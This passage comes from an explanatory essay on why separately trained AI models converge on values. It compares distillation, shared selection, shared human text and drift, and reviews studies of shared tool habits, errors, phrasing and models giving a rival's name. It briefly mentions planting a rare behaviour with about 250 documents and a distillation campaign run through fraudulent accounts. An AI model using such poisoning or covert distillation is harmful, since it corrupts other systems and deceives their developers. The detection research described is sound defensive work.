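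*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), however, found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on the test, but that it made no difference whether the data were political. Scores on the test depend so heavily on wording and answer format that they could easily fail to show a real effect, so the open-ended questions in *Value Drifts* are probably the better guide.

### Why separately trained networks become alike

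Experiments with small networks can isolate causes that occur together in commercial models. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks and controlled how much of their data or task was the same. They compared the networks' representations, the lists of numbers that a network produces internally for each input. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar.

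In the data experiments, the two networks in each pair had the same architecture, task and amount of data, but shared anywhere from none to all of their training examples. Similarity generally rose with the overlap, in both image classifiers and small language models. To vary only the task, the researchers made 800,000 images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. Both networks saw the same images, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the networks became.

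Li and colleagues compared the effects of data overlap and task overlap using mutual information, which here measures how well the degree of overlap predicts the resulting similarity. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together. The ranking is only rough, because the task figure comes from one kind of image network and the other two are averages over several kinds of model. In two sets of image classifiers, however, networks that shared more classes represented familiar images less similarly.

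Chatbots from rival developers overlap in their training data and in the tasks they are trained for. The effect of shared data supports the human-text explanation, but the effect of shared tasks fits convergent selection at least as well.

Even complete overlap leaves some differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. If two models give the next token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

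Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)),

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models make identical predictions.

The models grew more alike in some phases of training and less alike in others, though their predictions improved throughout. For about 16 training steps they stayed close to their starting point, at which every token is almost equally likely. They then converged sharply until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

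The models' predictions also converged more on frequent words and on grammatical words such as determiners and pronouns than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they started. Opinions depend mostly on the words where predictions converged least, so training on the same text doesn't guarantee the same opinions in models this small. The trend with size favours the human-text explanation more, since commercial models are far larger, but Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions rather than values.

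### Whether models converge as they grow

A broader theory predicts that this trend will continue. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. They give three reasons:

- A network that has to perform many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from.
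- A larger network is more likely to find the best one.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, instead of exaggerating them. Large models trained on similarly skewed text would then be biased to a similar degree.

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the captions to language models and the pictures to vision models. For each item, they found the *k* nearest neighbours in each model's representation and measured the fraction the two models shared. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,024 items and *k* = 10, so the match is above chance but far from complete.

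Some of the reported convergence was an artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they represent each input with more numbers and have more layers to search for a match. They measured the chance level by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

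*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputed the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. It found that when all the items in each representation are joined into the tree with the shortest total length, more capable models share more links. Agreement weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match, so models seem to converge on which things are related, but much less on how closely. The trend may also have a limit. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between image and text models on a fixed number of neighbours drops when the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions, and that recent, stronger language models no longer increase it much.

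Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* explains that convergence between language and vision models is more impressive than convergence between models trained on the same data, which may grow alike only because they get better at capturing that data's quirks. That possibility weakens the case that models converge on a shared picture of reality, but it fits the human-text explanation, in which a political lean is one of the quirks.

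### Similar representations, different values

Two models could both connect the death penalty with deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, and still argue opposite sides. Huh and colleagues' argument works best for facts, because a network with a false picture of the world predicts badly. To predict human writing, a model must be able to continue both an abolitionist's essay and a prosecutor's speech, but it doesn't need to take a side in the way it needs accurate facts. In *Imprinting*, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teacher models had nearly equal general knowledge but made very different choices.

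*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that values converge with scale. It inferred each model's priorities from many choices between pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models had more similar priorities, across model families. The paper suggests that overlapping pretraining data cause this but did not test it, and post-training could produce the same pattern if developers train their larger models in similar ways. Values also remained easy to change. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

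*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models rate words more like people do on most dimensions of meaning, but not on emotion, which is probably more closely related to values than most of the other dimensions.

Base models can already differ in their values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same human preferences,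 yet the highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models. This supports the claim that values can originate in pretraining and survive later training, but it is evidence against the claim that models uniformly inherit their values from human text. When they compared assistant versions of Llama and Gemma at many sizes, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widened as the models grew, whereas it should have narrowed if values converge with scale. The developers of both models train on huge collections of web text, but neither publishes its full mixture, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference comes from the text or from something else in pretraining.

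## What each explanation predicts

Copying between models, independent selection and training on shared human text can all produce the same left-of-centre answers, so the answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause. The explanations differ in their other predictions, such as which incidental features two models should share and which models should lack the left-of-centre lean. Geneticists have a method for a similar problem, which arises when several populations carry the same favoured gene.

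### How geneticists distinguish the routes

Lee and Coop (2019) describe their 2017 method in *Population genomics perspectives on convergent adaptation*. The favoured gene may look the same whatever its history, so they examine the neutral variation on either side of it. This variation spreads along with the gene, a process called hitchhiking, so it shows which chromosome the favoured variant was on when it began to spread.

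The method relies on coancestry, roughly the chance that two chromosomes inherited a given position from the same recent ancestor. Coancestry is highest at the favoured gene and falls with distance from it, because recombination has had more opportunity to intervene. Lee and Coop compare chromosomes within one population and between populations, and each history leaves its own pattern:

- If a new mutation arose in each population, it landed on a different chromosome each time and had different neighbours. Coancestry near the gene is high within each population but no higher than usual between them.
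- If both populations selected an older variant from a common ancestor, they share a short stretch around it. The variant had been present in each population for a long time before selection began, and recombination replaced its more distant neighbours separately in each. Coancestry therefore falls faster with distance between populations than within them.
- If migrants brought the variant across during the sweep, a long stretch of chromosome came with it, and recombination had little time to break it up. Coancestry between populations falls about as slowly as it does within them.

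Lee and Coop then calculate how probable the observed variation is under each of these models, and under a model with no selection. They also describe a sweep that finished in the common ancestor before the populations split. Such a sweep leaves long shared stretches, as migration does, but each population has since added its own mutations. They don't count this as convergence, because selection acted only once.

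### What the method found in grapes and other species

Wang, Fiscus and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of introgression and parallel adaptation across North American Vitis species*, applied the method to eight species of wild grape. They found 734 shared sweeps, meaning sweeps in different species that overlapped for more than 60 percent of their length. Some overlap would occur by chance, so they shuffled the sweeps' positions around the genome and remeasured the overlap. In 22 of the 28 pairs of species, the real overlap was significantly greater than the overlap after shuffling.

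Of the 734 shared sweeps, 663 fitted one of the three models of convergence clearly better than the neutral model. Independent mutation was the best fit for 34 of these, or about 5 percent. Introgression, the movement of genes between species through interbreeding, was the best fit for 56 percent, and older variation for 39 percent. For 140 of the 663, the best model was not clearly better than the second-best. Even if all 140 were independent mutations, independent mutation would account for only about a quarter of the 663.

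The proportions of repeated adaptation that come from older variation, migration and new mutations vary widely between species. In *Repeated genetic adaptation under demographic limits in kiwifruit*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) attributed nearly 90 percent of the repeated adaptation in two kiwifruit species to older variation, 9.8 percent to migration and 2.4 percent to new mutations. In *The population genetics of convergent adaptation in maize and teosinte*, Tittes, Lorant and colleagues (2025) found that migration was the most common route. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) found that new mutations contributed substantially. The genes that changed repeatedly in the cavefish were longer than average, and longer genes have more places where a useful mutation can occur.

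Differences in the opportunity to interbreed probably explain much of this variation. All the grape species can interbreed, but introgression was less common between species that had separated longer ago. The 5 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI developers arrive at a value independently. The grapes do show that a trait can be under selection in many lineages and still have come to most of them from a shared source.

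The method sometimes can't distinguish between explanations. *Parallel and nonparallel genomic responses contribute to herbicide resistance in Ipomoea purpurea* applied it to a common weed. In the genomic region that differed most between resistant and susceptible plants, migration and older variation fit the data about equally well.

### From chromosomes to language models

In this analogy, mutation stands for separate selection, older variation for human text, and migration for transfer. The shared value corresponds to the favoured gene, and arbitrary details correspond to the neighbouring genes. An arbitrary detail is a feature that no task, customer or rule requires, such as the surname a model gives to a fictional doctor. Wanting a balanced assistant gives two companies a reason to produce similar balance, but not the same surname. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) applies this principle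 to models that use software tools, looking for similarities that their instructions did not require.

The analogy with genetics is loose, partly because models have no known equivalent of distance along a chromosome. Lee and Coop distinguish migration from older variation by how quickly coancestry falls with that distance. In models, researchers can check whether details match, but not whether the matches decline at the predicted rate.

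The genetic method also needs lineages without the trait. *rdmc*, a software version of the method (Tittes, 2020), requires at least three populations that adapted and three that did not, along with neutral variation from elsewhere in the genome. For AI models, the populations that did not adapt would correspond to developers whose models show no left lean on abstract policy questions, and such developers are hard to find.

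Human text as a shared source could fit either of two evolutionary histories. If the text makes a tendency available and each company's training brings it out, the case resembles selection acting on the same older genetic variation in separate populations. If learning to predict the text is enough to produce the tendency, the case resembles a variant that had already spread throughout the common ancestor, and developers need not have selected anything. Unlike populations that have split from their ancestor, developers return to their common source, the web, for each new base model. The web now also contains chatbot answers, so a single download can include both the shared human text and output from other models, which is comparable to migration between populations.

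### The predictions compared

In the table, an "unexposed" model is one trained without text, labels or scores from other developers' models. Each column describes what to expect if that explanation alone accounted for the shared values.

| | Transfer between models | Separate selection | Common human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary details | Models share them as well as the value, including details that are rare in human writing | Models share the value but match on details no more than unrelated models do | Models share details that are common in human writing, but not one model's inventions |
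| Documented ancestry | Students most resemble their own teacher | Models resemble each other most where customers, rules and raters are similar | Models resemble each other most where pretraining text is similar |
| Timing | The trait appears in one model first, and in others only after they have access to its output | The trait appears in each model after the pressure on its developer begins | Base models already have the trait, including those from before chatbots were common |
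| Amount of exposure | More of the source's output in training produces more of the trait | The amount of model-written text makes no difference | The slant of the human text matters, and the amount of model-written text doesn't |
| Unexposed models | They lack the trait | They have the trait if their developers face the same pressure | They have the trait |
| Changed pressures | The trait follows changes in the source model once others train on its new output | The trait weakens in each model whose developer faces a new pressure | New post-training may hide the trait, but the base model keeps it |

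Several of these predictions are hard to test. Timing can be useful evidence when independent dates are available. Moran and colleagues estimated that the favoured variants in cavefish were 150,000 to 190,000 generations old, and that the fish had entered the caves 160,000 to 190,000 generations ago. These dates fit the idea that life in the caves created the selection pressure. The release dates of AI models are public, but outsiders rarely know when a company began collecting a rival's answers or changed its instructions to raters. A new political demand also reaches every company at about the same time, so similar models could appear together with or without copying.

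Documented ancestry does not by itself show that a model's values were copied, because a company that distils a rival's model is often building a similar product for similar customers. The student could resemble its teacher because of copying, selection for similar uses, or both. A more useful test would compare students with different teachers but otherwise the same base model, data and customers.

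If a model that was never trained on a rival model's answers still has the trait, that is strong evidence that transfer is unnecessary, while the trait's absence is weaker evidence for transfer. Most models that are certain to be unexposed are old and also lack modern post-training, so they could lack the trait because they had no preference tuning. A fair test would give an unexposed model the same post-training as modern models, with people writing and rating all the answers.

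The predictions also overlap when several causes act together. An unexposed model may then have a weak version of the trait, exposure may increase it, and a change in the rating instructions may reduce it. Such evidence would show how much each cause contributes but would not identify a single correct explanation.

### Chance as a fourth explanation

Models could also come to share a trait by luck. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, represents what a model knows as a list of items, such as facts or habits, each with a frequency. The next model learns from *n* samples of its parent's output, and each item's new frequency is its share of those samples. This is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard genetic model of drift, in which frequencies change only because each generation is a finite sample of the one before. Let *H* be the probability that two random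 samples from a model are different items. With no fresh human data, its average after *t* generations is

*H*ₜ = *H*₀(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

Diversity shrinks, but no particular item has an advantage. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves this for a simple model of text that programs repeatedly learn from and replace. A word's expected frequency stays constant, but rare words are the most likely to disappear. If a word makes up a fraction *p* of the text, the chance that it is missing from a new batch of *M* words is (1 − *p*)ᴹ. In a batch of a million words, that chance is 37 percent for a one-in-a-million word and less than 0.01 percent for a word ten times as common.

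Drift is a poor explanation for a leaning that nearly all models share. Suppose ten developers each train new models only on their own earlier ones, starting from text in which 64 percent of the slanted documents lean left, as in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Drift does not change the expected share of left-leaning documents, so each lineage has a 64 percent chance of eventually producing only left-leaning text and a 36 percent chance of producing only right-leaning text. Two lineages would agree 54 percent of the time, and all ten would end up on the left only about 1 percent of the time. Drift would also take far too long, because with 100,000 slanted documents per generation, ten generations would remove only about 0.01 percent of the diversity.

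Drift matters more when developers train on the same data. If a rare opinion or turn of phrase disappears from the web, every model later trained on the web will lack it, even though no company selected against it or copied a particular rival. Models that all lack something rare are therefore weaker evidence of copying than models that all share something odd.

Fresh human data counteract drift. In Gilestro's model, adding *m* human samples to each generation keeps diversity at about 2*m* / (2*m* + 1) of its level in the human data, as long as *m* is much smaller than *n*. The effect depends on the number of human samples, not their share of the training data. One sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95 percent.

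This may also affect how researchers should measure exposure. Gilestro connects the rule to an earlier finding that about 250 documents can plant a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes, even though the larger models train on far more text. If values spread in the same way, the number of a rival's answers in the training data would matter more than their share of it. But values may not spread this way, because few documents contradict a planted rare behaviour, whereas many contradict a political leaning.

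Real networks also depart from pure drift. Gilestro's image generator concentrated on its most common outputs, while small networks that generate sequences did the opposite, giving some probability to outputs absent from their training data. If language models behaved like the image generator, they could turn a modest majority view in the training text into a nearly unanimous one in every lineage. This would look as if companies had selected the same values independently, but the cause would be how networks learn.

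### How much a match is worth

Suppose that two models agree on nine of ten arbitrary yes-or-no details. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly this supports copying. It is the probability of seeing such a result if one model copied the other, divided by its probability if neither did. If copying produces agreement on 90 percent of details, and models that did not copy agree half the time by chance, the ratio is

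(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.5⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 40.

Now suppose that both models learned from the same human text, and that this alone makes them agree on 80 percent of such details. The ratio becomes

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.8⁹ × 0.2) ≈ 1.4.

Someone who thought copying was 20 percent likely should raise that to 91 percent in the first calculation, but only to 27 percent in the second. The two calculations use the same models and matches and differ only in the baseline, the agreement to expect without copying. That difference is enough to turn strong evidence into nearly worthless evidence. With a baseline of 80 percent, it would take about 90 matches on 100 details to reach a ratio of 40.

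Both calculations multiply the probabilities for separate details. This assumes that the details are independent under each explanation, so that a match on one does not make a match on another more likely. The assumption often fails, as when a general readiness to refuse made models look alike on dozens of values. If ten details all reflect a single habit, a match on all ten gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, whereas ten independent matches would give about 357. The researcher must also choose the details before seeing the results, because anyone who checks a thousand details can find ten that match.

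Shared details are stronger evidence of copying when they are rare. If unrelated models share an unusual error 1 percent of the time, and copying passes it on half the time, a single match has a likelihood ratio of 50, which is higher than that of the nine matches in the example. Lee and Coop likewise find repeated selection more surprising when the variant started out rare. They measure how much selection it takes to spread a variant from frequency *x* to the whole population as −2 ln *x*, which is 18.4 for a variant that starts at 1 in 10,000 and 1.4 for one that starts at one half.

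The baseline similarity from common text can be very high. It can evidently make separately trained models as similar as a fine-tuned model and its base, at least in what they say about facts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models 250 prompts, mostly about facts, and compared the 20 tokens that each model's late internal activity most favoured as the next one. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.22 for models with no known relationship, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data. The two higher averages come from only three pairs each, and after a correction for shared vocabulary they are nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.35.

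Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. They therefore used a detail whose baseline they knew exactly, the order of the training examples. Developers usually shuffle these examples, and a model memorizes the later ones slightly better. If another model also assigns higher probability to the later examples, common text, customers or rules can't explain it, because the order was random. The test works well for models built on the original's weights, but it requires the training order, which companies seldom publish.

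Another solution is to compare a model with an earlier version or relative of it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained 19 student models on the outputs of known teachers, then tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates. Choosing the teacher whose answers the student assigned the highest probability worked in 29 percent of cases when the teacher was a Llama model and in none when it was a Qwen or OpenAI model. Some teachers write text that almost any model can predict easily. Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher every time when they instead measured how much more probable each candidate's answers were under the student than under the earlier version or relative.

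## Whether models share arbitrary details as well as values

A model that learned from another's output should have picked up habits that no task, customer or rule requires. Researchers have looked for such habits in how models use software, the mistakes they make, their phrasing and the names they give themselves. They found matches in all four, but many of the matches have explanations other than copying.

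### Optional steps in using software

An AI agent completes tasks by calling tools, such as programs that look up an order or cancel a flight. Every agent that cancels a reservation has to call the cancellation tool, so the fact that two models both call it isn't evidence of copying. But looking up the reservation first to double-check it is optional, and only some models do it.

*When Agents Look the Same* classes a tool as mandatory for a task if every model that completed the task used it, and optional if only some did. Two models' score is the share of optional tools that both use or both skip, averaged over tasks. Counting mandatory tools too would have raised the scores of rival companies' models by about 12 points.

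The study tested 18 models from eight companies on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The 18 include some models more than once, with different reasoning settings. The study compared each one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, set to reason before acting. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Model | Agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on optional tools |
|---|---|
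| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot), with reasoning | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 81.0% |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, without reasoning | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 71.3% |
| Kimi-K2, without reasoning | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 68.1% |

Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did, but this is weak evidence of copying. Its lead was only 1.6 points, and changing the setting that controls how random Kimi-K2's choices are moved its score by 4.5 points. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2 was less like Claude than GPT-5 was. Two rival models also scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did with its reasoning switched off. If a model can resemble its rivals more than it resembles itself in another mode, the score is a poor way to tell whether one model was copied from another.

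A closer comparison of Kimi-K2, Claude and GPT-5 gives more support to copying. When handling one exchange request, Claude and Kimi both tried to find the customer by email address, while GPT-5 went straight to name and postcode. On tasks the models completed, Kimi and Claude agreed on 66 percent of optional tools, GPT-5 and Claude on 20 percent, and Kimi and GPT-5 on 14 percent. Each optional tool divides the three models two against one, so the figures add up to 100, and each pair would score about 33 percent if no pair were especially alike. On tasks the models failed, however, Kimi agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (39 percent) than with Claude (36 percent).

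GPT-5 may simply be unusual. The study compared eight models with both Claude and GPT-5 on a broader score that also covers the order of steps and the reuse of results. All eight were closer to Claude, DeepSeek-R1 by 7.7 points and Kimi-K2 by 5.8.

Which optional steps a model takes also depends on its instructions. In a small test of 14 tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and Claude on optional tools rose from 21 to 76 percent when both ran inside OpenHands, a software framework whose instructions are to combine actions and use efficient tools. Similar instructions can therefore produce similar habits in models from different developers without copying. If developers train their agents under similar instructions, some of those habits could persist without the instructions.

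### What deliberate distillation changed

*When Agents Look the Same* tested whether its measures respond to copying by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing airline and retail tasks. It then measured the fine-tuned model's similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which had not contributed to the training. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Similarity to Claude, before and after | Similarity to R1, before and after |
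|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| Order of steps | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Reuse of earlier results | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Average | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |

The new average rose for the teacher and fell for the other model, so it can identify the teacher, at least in this one case. A standard measure of how similar two sequences of actions are rose by almost the same amount for both models, so it couldn't have shown which one was the teacher.

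Most of the student's increased similarity to Claude came from the reuse of results, but on that measure it also became more similar to R1. A student that gets better at the job will probably reuse results more, whoever taught it. Agreement with Claude on optional tools, the measure on which Kimi-K2 stood out, rose by only 0.05. The clearer effect was that the student stopped making R1's choices. With one student and one teacher, the experiment can't show whether a score like Kimi-K2's implies copying, or how much.

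Outside evidence makes it more plausible that Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed partly at reasoning and tool use. It based the accusation on request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the outcome, and it didn't identify which Kimi models the exchanges helped to train. The accusation concerns the same skill in which *When Agents Look the Same* found the resemblance, and it provides no information about Kimi's values.

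### Shared mistakes

A model trained on another model's answers will also learn some of the wrong ones, so shared mistakes seem to be a sign of copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

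More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models had the same developer. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by about 13.5 points. On the second leaderboard, the two effects were closer, at 6.6 and 5 points respectively.

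This pattern makes shared errors weaker evidence of copying, because models can come to share errors just by improving. Weak models get ordinary questions wrong, and their wrong answers are spread across the options. Strong models answer those questions correctly, so their remaining errors come mostly from questions that have one especially tempting wrong answer or an incorrect answer key.

Suppose models that have had no influence on one another take a test with 80 ordinary questions and 20 trick questions, each with four options. Models that miss an ordinary question pick a wrong option at random, but 90 percent of those that miss a trick question pick the same wrong option. Two weak models that each miss half the ordinary questions and 80 percent of the trick questions will give the same answer to about 52 percent of the questions they both miss. For two strong models that each miss 10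 percent of the ordinary questions and 60 percent of the trick questions, the figure is about 77 percent.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right and some questions are harder than others. Their data don't rule out copying either, since the most accurate models might also have learned the most from the same teacher models. Such data are more useful for finding pairs of models that agree far more often than most. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about a fifth of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Tempting wrong answers affect every capable model, so they can't explain why this pair matched almost perfectly.

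Forecasts have a different baseline problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. If the outcomes have variance *V*, and two models' forecasts vary with variance *v* but are unrelated to the outcomes and to each other, the errors correlate at

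*V* / (*V* + *v*).

For events that happen half the time, *V* is 0.25. Two programs that ignored the questions and picked random forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would have a *v* of 0.04, and their errors would correlate at 0.86. The real models were much better than random, so 0.86 isn't the right baseline for them, but the example shows that a correlation near 0.8 doesn't by itself show that models forecast alike. The study compares its correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

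The study also sorted questions into five subjects and compared the models' average error in each with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. The two patterns correlated at 0.87, and both groups overestimated the chance of technological developments most, by about 25 points. Those forecasters can't have learned this from chatbots, so the models may have picked up a human habit from human text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five subjects and both groups' errors were again measured against the same outcomes.

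### Shared wording

Open-ended requests should reveal copying better, because they have no correct answer for models to converge on. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause, but they mention shared data and contamination by model-written text as possibilities.

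For scale, they noted that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is far too low, since any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. The least similar pairs of models in the original study therefore gave answers about as alike as two answers with different ideas.

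Some repetition remains after this correction. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas. This comparison doesn't measure the excess similarity between rival companies' models.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2 percent of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer ones. Models could have settled on the river separately, because people have compared time to one since antiquity and it is the most familiar choice in human writing. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling images that avoid clichés, across twelve topics, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The models evidently had other ideas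 available and gave the obvious one by default.

Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a baseline, a phrase like "Elevate your iPhone with our" is hard to assess, because human advertisers write that way too.

*When Agents Look the Same* also compared wording, using a Gemini model to rate similarity to Claude from 1 to 5. Kimi-K2 with reasoning scored 3.65, close to the 3.85 of Claude Opus 4.1, while GPT-5 scored 2.70. Kimi and Claude both responded to progress with "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", which no customer-service task requires. However, Gemini was instructed to look for signs of distillation, which may have made it more likely to find them. In the distillation experiment, similarity to Claude's wording rose by 1.36 points, but similarity to R1's also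 rose by 0.81, so much of the gain wasn't specific to the teacher.

### Models that give another model's name

A model that identifies itself as a competitor's product seems to show an ideal arbitrary detail for detecting copying, because no company wants its model to do this. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses such errors as one of its two measures of distillation.

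Models commonly give the wrong name. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* (2026) put 32 prompts, such as "What is your name?", to 102 models in English and Chinese, and more than a third named another company's model at least once. Kimi K2.5 did so in 39 percent of its answers, sometimes introducing itself as Claude in response to "hi". But Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, and few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek. The web contains a lot of text about chatbots, so a model that has learned to sound like a chatbot may instead be giving a name that is familiar from that text.

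In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether a model's name can spread to other models through text that never mentions it. They fine-tuned nine base models and ten finished assistants on each teacher model's answers to 1,000 everyday questions. The teachers included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers excluded any question or answer that mentioned an AI model or company. They then asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. As a control, they also fine-tuned the models on human-written answers to the same everyday questions.

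The 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 called itself Claude in 2.8 percent of its answers after training on the human answers and in 52.8 percent after training on Claude's. It called itself GPT in 25.6 percent of its answers before any fine-tuning, 45.5 percent after training on the human answers, and 70.5 percent after training on GPT-4o's. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model only on human answers and still get an assistant that often calls itself GPT.

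This is probably because the base models had already learned from the web how each chatbot writes and what it calls itself. Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. The effect was larger in base models with more recent training data, and Pythia, whose data predate ChatGPT, didn't acquire the GPT identity. The fine-tuned models also tended to name older, more famous versions than the one whose outputs they were trained on. This fits the persona selection model, since prose in Claude's style is evidence that the speaker is the character called Claude.

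Style was the main cue that led models to claim to be Claude. For the three assistants that had changed most after training on Claude's answers, another model rewrote those answers in "caveman" English, with lines such as "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro", and removed the formatting. Training on the rewritten answers removed nearly the whole effect in two of the three. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, claims to be Claude still rose by 28 points, compared with 66 after training on the original answers, so that model apparently responded to the content as well. Each condition had only one training run, and the effect varied widely among finished assistants. Nvidia's Nemotron models barely changed, possibly because Nvidia had trained their identity more firmly.

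*Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* broadly reproduced the effect and complicated the explanation. It had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini imitate one another, then trained three student models on the imitations in 36 runs. The students' writing moved towards the imitated model by about 11 points on an automatic classifier, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points. Their claims to be the model that had written the text stayed 17.7 points higher than after training on human answers. Some feature of the real author's text that the imitation didn't remove must have caused these claims. That feature could still be style, because the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of the 36 runs, the classifier still rated the student's writing as more like the real author's than the imitated model's.

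### A name without the values

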